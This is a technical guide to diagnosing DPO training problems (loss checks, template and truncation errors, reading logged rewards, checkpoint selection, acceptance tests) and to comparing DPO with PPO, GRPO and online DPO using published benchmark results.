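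Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, adds noise to the policy's log-probabilities. Hugging Face disables it by default in both the policy and the reference model. If a custom script leaves it on in the policy alone, the margins scatter around zero, which raises the average loss because the loss function is convex. A standard deviation of 0.5 in the margins raises the first loss to about 0.724. A newly created adapter usually has no effect until its first update, so checking the first loss can miss dropout inside it.

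Lambert recommends computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half. But the saved values go out of date if someone later changes the chat template or the length limit, because they were computed on different text. The mismatch will usually show in the first loss.

### Errors that leave the first loss at 0.693

Many errors affect both models equally, so the first loss looks normal.

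If a run crashes and someone restarts it by loading the half-trained policy as a new model, the trainer also uses that policy as the reference. The loss returns to 0.693, and training no longer compares the policy with the original SFT model. To detect this, a team can save the SFT model's log-probabilities for twenty fixed responses and compare them with the reference model's at every start.

**Shared weights.** If a script accidentally uses one set of weights for both the policy and the reference model, every update changes both. The loss stays at 0.693 for the whole run, but the policy keeps changing, and nothing slows it down because every pair keeps a weight of one half. A flat loss therefore suggests shared weights if the model's answers are changing, and underfitting if they aren't.

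**Mismatched chat templates.** A chat template is the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Hugging Face's trainer applies it to data stored as conversations, but plain-text data must already contain the right markup. A script may leave the template out, apply it twice or use a different one from SFT. The usual symptoms are good training metrics with little change in the deployed model, or stray role labels in its answers. Decoding a few training examples and comparing them, token by token, with the deployed model's input should reveal the mismatch.

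**Prompt tokens in the loss.** The loss should count only response tokens. Counting the prompt too is harmless in ordinary DPO, because both responses follow the same prompt and its log-probability cancels in the margin. But it distorts the logged log-probabilities, and it changes any loss that averages over tokens or adds an SFT term, because the prompt no longer cancels. The symptom is that logged log-probabilities become more negative as the prompt gets longer. Comparing one logged value with the sum of the response tokens' log-probabilities shows whether the prompt is being counted.

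**Missing endings.** The trainer's default limit of 1,024 tokens covers the prompt and response together, and the trainer cuts longer sequences from the end. A 900-token prompt leaves room for only 124 tokens of response. If the two responses are identical up to the cut, the pair provides no training signal. If only the chosen response loses its end-of-sequence token, training lowers the probability of that token in the rejected response without raising it in the chosen one. The model may then learn not to stop, so its answers run to the generation limit.

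Before training, a script should count how many chosen and rejected responses the token limit cuts off. The team can then raise the limit or drop the affected pairs. Shi and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, while Barla and colleagues kept the total at 1,024 but limited prompts to 512.

Padding can also remove the end-of-sequence token from the loss. When a tokeniser has no padding token, Hugging Face's trainer pads with the end-of-sequence token. Custom code that excludes every token with that ID from the loss will also exclude the real endings. Printing the last token counted in the loss for a few responses exposes the mistake.

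**Sums and averages.** If the code averages the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them, the margins hardly move at a β of 0.1. A logged value near −1 for a 200-token response suggests an average, since a sum would normally be in the negative tens or hundreds. Shi and colleagues trained DPO on sums but reported averages, so their plots aren't comparable with the raw values in most training logs.

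Another test, which takes a few minutes, is to train on 16 pairs for a few dozen updates, then repeat the run from the start with the labels swapped. The loss should fall steeply in the first run, and the preferences should reverse in the second. If the preferences don't reverse, the code may be reading the wrong columns.

### Reading the rewards and log-probabilities

Hugging Face's trainer logs the average implicit reward and log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. The rewards are easy to misread because they are scaled by β.

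Suppose the chosen responses have an average reward of −2 at β = 0.1. Dividing by β gives an average log-ratio of −20, so the probability of a typical chosen response is now about $e^{-20} \approx 2\times10^{-9}$ times what it was under the reference model. Small changes per token can produce this large drop. If the response has 200 tokens, the log-ratio averages −0.1 per token, so each token is only about 10% less likely.

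The log-ratio that a given reward represents depends on β. At β = 0.01, a reward of −2 is a log-ratio of −200, and each of the 200 tokens is 63% less likely. Rewards from runs with different values of β are therefore comparable only after they are divided by β.

The average per token can also hide a concentrated change. If two tokens account equally for the whole log-ratio of −20, each has become about 22,000 times less likely. Those two tokens might be the word that makes an answer correct. The change at each token is worth plotting for a few dozen important responses.

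The next table gives four invented patterns in the log-probabilities of training pairs, measured from the start of the run, with β = 0.1.

| Pattern | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +5 | −15 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −15 | −40 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| Both rise | +10 | +3 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Chosen falls, rejected rises | −6 | +4 | −1.0 | 1.313 |

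Even when the chosen responses become more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as most people expect with DPO, the model may still be learning to write longer answers or memorising the pairs.

The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall, and here that case has the lowest loss of the four. Lambert shows a run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the probability of the chosen responses can drift down. Whether the fall matters depends on the task and on how good the chosen responses were.

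When both rise, the model may still be learning the general style of the data, which a longer SFT stage could have taught it. In safety training, this pattern is a warning sign, as noted earlier.

If the probability of the chosen responses falls while that of the rejected ones rises, reversed labels are the first thing to check. If this happens only on held-out pairs, the model has probably memorised its training data, or the training and held-out pairs were labelled to different standards.

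### Why the log can't replace sampled answers

None of these patterns shows whether the answers are improving. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the best models usually gave middling probabilities to the chosen and rejected responses. The models with the most likely chosen responses and the least likely rejected ones were not the best. In the summary experiments, the win rate rose as the chosen responses became less likely, then fell as their probability dropped further, so a decline in that probability can accompany either better or worse answers.

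The log also can't reveal which other responses gained probability, so someone has to generate new answers and examine them.

Shi and colleagues found a warning sign that takes little compute to track, the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens. This entropy is highest when all ten are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Under DPO, it rose at first and then began to fall, often at about the time the win rate peaked. Their explanation is that training first makes tokens from the chosen responses less dominant, which makes answers more varied, and then makes less suitable tokens dominant.

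Runs with the hinge loss got worse in a different way. Entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell. The model then sampled unlikely tokens more often, which can make it switch languages mid-answer.

These signs come from two models from one company, with a reward model as the judge. Hugging Face's `entropy` metric covers the whole vocabulary, while the study used only the top ten tokens, so a threshold from the study wouldn't apply to it. A downturn is a good reason to generate answers immediately, but not enough reason to end a run.

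### When to stop

A team should save checkpoints often enough to catch an early peak. Hugging Face's trainer saves one every 500 updates by default, so it would miss a peak at update 180. Saving a checkpoint every 5% of the first epoch and testing one every 10% is a reasonable start.

At each test, the current policy and the SFT model answer the same few hundred prompts. A judge compares each pair of answers, shown in random order, and the results are corrected for length. The same answers also provide an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models.

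Small differences between checkpoints are mostly noise. With 256 prompts, the number used in the summary experiments, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, it is just under 2 points. The following rule allows for this:

- Stop when three tests in a row fail to beat the best win rate by more than one standard error.
- Stop at once if a safety or repetition limit fails and a second sample confirms it.
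- Keep the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best, because it has usually drifted least.

If the first test gives the best result, the learning rate is probably too high. If the win rate is still rising at the end of the epoch, a second epoch or a smaller β may help.

The learning-rate schedule complicates the choice of checkpoint. By default, the learning rate falls steadily to zero by the planned end of the run, so the model is still changing quickly a quarter of the way through. If the best checkpoint comes early, it is worth training again with a shorter schedule that ends at that point and comparing the two models.

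### The acceptance test

The final test should use new prompts. A team that picks the best of ten noisy results will tend to pick one that was partly lucky, so the win rate on the original prompts will be too high. The team should also set its limits before training. It should run every test on the SFT model as well, so that it can distinguish damage caused by DPO from faults that were already there.

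| What to test | Prompts | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Ordinary requests, including some for long answers | Answers that loop, never end or switch language | Any clear rise |
| Refusals | Unsafe requests, and harmless ones that sound unsafe | Refusal rate for each group | Fewer refusals in the first group or more in the second |
| Length | Ordinary requests, including some for short answers | Median length and share reaching the token limit | Longer answers with no gain after correcting for length |
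| Unrelated skills | Mathematics, code, factual questions and other languages | Correct answers | A fall larger than sampling error |

Detecting rare failures takes many samples. If none of 300 answers contains a loop, the true rate is probably below 1%. If only 30 answers are checked and none contains a loop, the rate could still be nearly 10%.

The team needs to test refusals from the first checkpoints onwards, because about a dozen updates cut them sharply in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. If one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, the team should also test whether the trained model abandons correct answers when a user objects, as OLMo-3-7B did.

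Factual questions belong in the test because chat quality and factual recall don't always improve together. On two sets of trivia and search questions, Shi and colleagues found that models that assigned a higher likelihood to the chosen responses recalled facts better, although models that assigned a slightly lower likelihood tended to answer open-ended prompts better. A checkpoint chosen only for its chat performance may therefore have lost some knowledge.

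The way the model generates its answers can hide a problem. Barla and colleagues always took the most likely token, while the summary experiments sampled from the model's full distribution. In the earlier example, an unjudged response had a probability of one in seven, but always choosing the most likely response would never have produced it. The model should be tested with the settings planned for deployment, and the safety and repetition checks should then be repeated with sampling from the full distribution.

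Automated scores also miss faults that nobody thought to measure, so someone should read at least 50 randomly chosen answers alongside the SFT model's. If a checkpoint fails one test, an earlier checkpoint may pass it with little drop in quality. Trying one takes far less work than collecting new preference pairs or changing the loss function.

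## Deciding between DPO and online reinforcement learning

PPO and online DPO sample and score new responses from the policy throughout training, whereas ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs.

### What sampling during training adds

Under offline DPO, a response that appears in no preference pair can gain probability without changing the loss. Under PPO, the same response is sampled more often as it becomes more probable. Each sample receives a score, and a low score pushes the response's probability back down. The KL penalty also applies to these samples. If training has raised a response's log-probability from −40 to −20, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 2, which is enough to offset a small error in the reward but not a large one.

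Sampling also lets a team use prompts that have no labelled responses. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO on questions from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model scoring its responses, accuracy on the test questions rose from 46% to 62%.

The scores can still be wrong, because a reward model learns from a fixed set of preferences and the policy moves away from the responses in that set. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that their preference model became less accurate on the policy's responses as training went on.

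In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO on ordinary chat requests, using a reward model to pick the better responses. Accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Answers also tended to grow longer in their chat runs, which they attribute to the reward model's bias toward longer responses.

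A higher benchmark score for the reward model does not guarantee a better policy. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on more data, which raised its score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained with PPO using the improved reward model averaged 61.6 across their benchmarks, slightly below the 62.2 achieved with the original.

### The 2024 benchmarks on code and dialogue

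The best-known evidence against DPO comes from Xu and colleagues, who also proved that every PPO solution minimises the DPO loss. They compared DPO and PPO on Code Llama 34B for programming and Llama 2 7B for dialogue. For CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, they generated 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them using the public examples, and ran ten on hidden tests. For APPS, an easier set, they gave the model five attempts per problem. They scored the dialogue with a separate reward model.

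| Training | CodeContests solved | APPS introductory problems solved | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% | 38.6% | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.0% | not tested | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 34.2% | 0.678 |
| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% | 0.718 |

After one epoch of DPO, the model solved no CodeContests problems, and much of its output was meaningless code. Its output had degenerated in the everyday sense of the word, on a task where almost any departure from a correct program makes the solution fail.

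The dialogue results are much closer. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% to 28%.

The CodeContests result is good evidence that DPO can wreck a working model. It is weaker evidence about how DPO compares with PPO, because the training data also differed. DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, while PPO learned from the model's own programs and their test results. The DPO model also ended far below its starting point, so anyone who had checked its programs during training would have kept an earlier checkpoint.

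Iterative DPO's poor result on APPS is harder to dismiss, because it used the model's own programs and still fell below SFT. However, as noted earlier, many problems had no correct sample.

PPO needed careful tuning to win. With batches of 64, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half of what the SFT model solved. Rescaling the advantages (how much better each sample did than expected) brought this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. Together, these changes raised PPO's score by 26 points, more than the gap between PPO and iterative DPO. Model size also mattered. On the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, tuned PPO solved 29.4%, slightly less than SFT's 30.0%.

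### How the gap shrinks when the preference data are the same

Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods more fairly. For each of five preference datasets, they trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and trained a reward model on the same pairs for PPO. The table gives average scores across 11 benchmarks and across the coding tests alone. The SFT model scored 56.8 overall and 45.1 on coding.

| Preference data | Overall, DPO | Overall, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
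|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, but by only 0.7 points on average. Changing the dataset moved DPO's overall score by more than six points, so a team with mediocre preference pairs would gain more from replacing them than from switching to PPO.

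PPO beat DPO in coding by an average of 2.9 points, mostly because of StackExchange and Nectar, where DPO had pushed the model below its starting score. PPO also led by an average of 2.3 points in safety, entirely because of the Chatbot Arena data, on which DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, their safety scores differed by less than a point. PPO therefore helped in these tests mainly by doing less harm when the data were poor. It scored lower than DPO on truthfulness, by 2.5 points on average and by eight on Nectar.

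Online training needs the same range of checks as DPO, because PPO can fail too. When Ivison and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model with PPO on a prompt set with extra mathematics and code, its average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. In a longer PPO run, AlpacaEval scores improved with continued training, while scores on GSM8K and a test of following precise instructions dropped.

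### Why fresh samples help

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the source of their training responses. Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of the source by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced human raters, relabelling four preference datasets and later judging the results. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online policy generated its own responses, and a smaller preference model trained on the relabelled pairs chose between them.

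At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policy usually won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The offline runs covered several learning rates, values of β and run lengths, while the online runs used only one setting, so the online policy's advantage didn't come from better tuning. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimised.

They then tested possible explanations for the gap. One was that online training simply covers more responses, so they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This closed much of the gap on Chatbot Arena but barely helped on the other three datasets. Another was that the original responses were too poor, so they trained offline on pairs written by the finished online policy, which was much better than the SFT model. The offline policy improved only slightly.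 Training on pairs written by the SFT model itself, from which training started, did help.

These results suggest that comparisons are most useful when they involve responses the policy is currently likely to write. An excellent response from later in training may be too different from the policy's current outputs to correct them. But slightly stale samples did no harm, as performance held steady under a small amount of shuffling.

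The experiments used models with 770 million parameters and a simulated judge, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings. But Lanchantin and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model. They varied how often the model that generates the responses received the latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are corrected for length.

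| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is related to PPO and has become the usual choice for training models to reason. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well in mathematics, and each did better on one of the two chat benchmarks. The choice of loss mattered much less than whether the samples were freshly generated.

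In mathematics, the generator did not have to be fully up to date, and updating it every 100 steps gave 58.9%. In chat, training was too unstable at that interval for it to be usable. A longer interval is useful because a separate group of machines can generate many responses in parallel while training continues.

In these runs, online DPO did not substantially lower the log-probability of the chosen responses, as offline DPO can, and adding an SFT term brought no benefit. But training sometimes diverged suddenly. The researchers reduced this problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that stops it from magnifying tiny gradients. In mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed increased the risk that answers would become shorter and worse.

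### Displacement and squeezing under GRPO

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and six of eight responses are correct. Each correct response then has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so GRPO pushes each wrong response down three times as hard as it pushes each correct one up.

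This downward push causes a milder version of likelihood displacement. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time, resetting the model after each. For some questions, the likelihood of the correct responses barely rose or even fell. Removing the downward push often made their gains in likelihood several times larger.

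The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong responses that were nearly right. One question asked how many odd primes are below 30. The wrong response listed all the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered eight instead of nine. GRPO penalised every token of that response, including the correct steps it shared with the correct responses.

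Still, the downward push was useful. Without it, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 41.14 to 39.84. Weakening the push only on the tokens that most resembled correct reasoning raised the average to 41.94. Most of that 0.8-point gain comes from one extra problem solved on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the method also raised the average in the other four settings.

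Displacement was far more serious when models used a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters to answer questions by writing search queries and reading the results. With ordinary GRPO, all four models' rewards collapsed within 300 steps.

In one GRPO run, a falling likelihood of correct responses gave warning well before the collapse. The likelihood declined slowly from about step 60, while the reward was still rising, then dropped sharply after step 120. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update made correct responses less likely on more than half of the sampled questions. By then, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, so GRPO was penalising good searches for mistakes later in the response.

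The researchers added a penalty that applies only when a search or answer worth keeping loses likelihood. All four runs became stable, and the average score of the 7-billion-parameter base model across seven question sets rose from 0.350 to 0.480. The 0.350 is the best published result from before the collapse, so part of the gain comes from training for longer. The penalty also keeps the policy close to its previous version in general, so it is hard to prove that displacement caused the collapse. PPO scored 0.431 with the same model, so the weakness doesn't affect every online method equally.

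In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the squeezing effect, in which pushing down rare responses concentrates probability on the most likely one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured Pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, Pass@128 did not rise steadily with training. More training made the model more reliable on some problems but did not steadily add to the problems it could solve.

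Their remedy alternates GRPO with rounds in which the model imitates a selection of its own earlier responses that favours unlikely ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised Pass@128 on the BRUMO contest by ten points to 63.33%, a difference of three problems out of 30. The stalled scores are consistent with squeezing but don't prove it, since a model may have run out of problems it can solve. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a related loss of variety in mathematics, where the entropy of the next-token distribution fell substantially with both online DPO and GRPO.

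Online training gives better information about the policy's current responses, but it doesn't remove the interference between similar responses. Some GRPO runs also omit the KL penalty, one of the safeguards that distinguish PPO from DPO.

### DPO in recent training recipes

Recent open models mostly use DPO alongside online reinforcement learning. Lambert lists several examples.

| Model | Where DPO comes in | How the developers use it |
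|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 (July 2025) | After SFT | On responses that include written reasoning |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | After SFT | On responses that include written reasoning |
| LFM2 (November 2025) | Before a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Length-normalised loss on partly refreshed samples |
| Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | In a single offline stage | Combined with a loss that classifies each response separately; a reward model that writes out its judgements scores the data |

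Apertus 1.5, as noted earlier, reverses the usual order and puts DPO after reinforcement learning.

LFM2 uses length normalisation and fresher samples as safeguards. Nemotron 3 uses a second loss that gives each response its own target. This should make it harder for both responses to lose probability together, but its use in Nemotron 3 doesn't show how much it helps.

The published ablations are more useful for deciding how to run DPO than whether to use it. The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 results described earlier cover the choice of pairs and loss, but neither set of results compares DPO with online reinforcement learning that uses the same amount of compute.

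Lambert thinks DPO is most useful in recipes like Olmo 3's, where training data from many teacher models leave the student with an uneven mixture of habits. He suspects it helps less in cleaner recipes. This is an experienced developer's judgement rather than a measured result, but it fits the finding that DPO's value depends heavily on the data.

### Which method to choose

Offline DPO is the sensible choice when a team has good preference pairs, no trustworthy way to score new responses and little computing power for generation. It suits changes in tone, helpfulness and instruction following, where many different answers are acceptable. It is a poor choice for competitive programming or mathematics if the only data are other people's right and wrong solutions.

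Iterative DPO is attractive once a team can score new responses reliably. It reuses the DPO code and needs only two responses per prompt in each update, so it takes less memory than GRPO. The generator can produce responses in bulk between rounds. The results of Lanchantin and colleagues suggest refreshing the generator every five or ten updates for chat and up to every 100 for mathematics, then adjusting the interval to suit the model and data. A team that can refresh it only once or twice may still benefit, but should expect a smaller gain.

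Online reinforcement learning is easiest to justify when a program can check the answer, few answers are acceptable, and the team has the resources to tune the run. PPO needs a value model, which predicts future reward, in addition to the policy and reference models. GRPO replaces the value model with a larger group of samples. Online DPO matched GRPO on Math500, so a team already running online DPO has little reason to switch to GRPO for the loss alone. Tracking the likelihood of correct responses is useful in any online method, because that likelihood fell before the reward did in the search experiments.

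If the only score comes from a learned reward model, more online training gives the policy more opportunity to exploit that model's errors. Adding prompts with checkable answers can limit the harm. When Lanchantin and colleagues mixed mathematics problems into the chat prompts, online DPO reached 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 35.0% and 50.4 after training on chat alone.

With a right-or-wrong reward, both online DPO and GRPO also need a starting model that sometimes succeeds. They learn nothing from a prompt if all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ contains both kinds is

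$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance that eight sampled answers include both correct and incorrect ones is 99% when $p$ is 50%, 34% when it is 5%, and 8% when it is 1%. A team can estimate $p$ from a few hundred prompts before choosing between DPO and online RL. If most prompts produce no correct answers, the team should start with SFT on correct solutions or with a set of easier problems.
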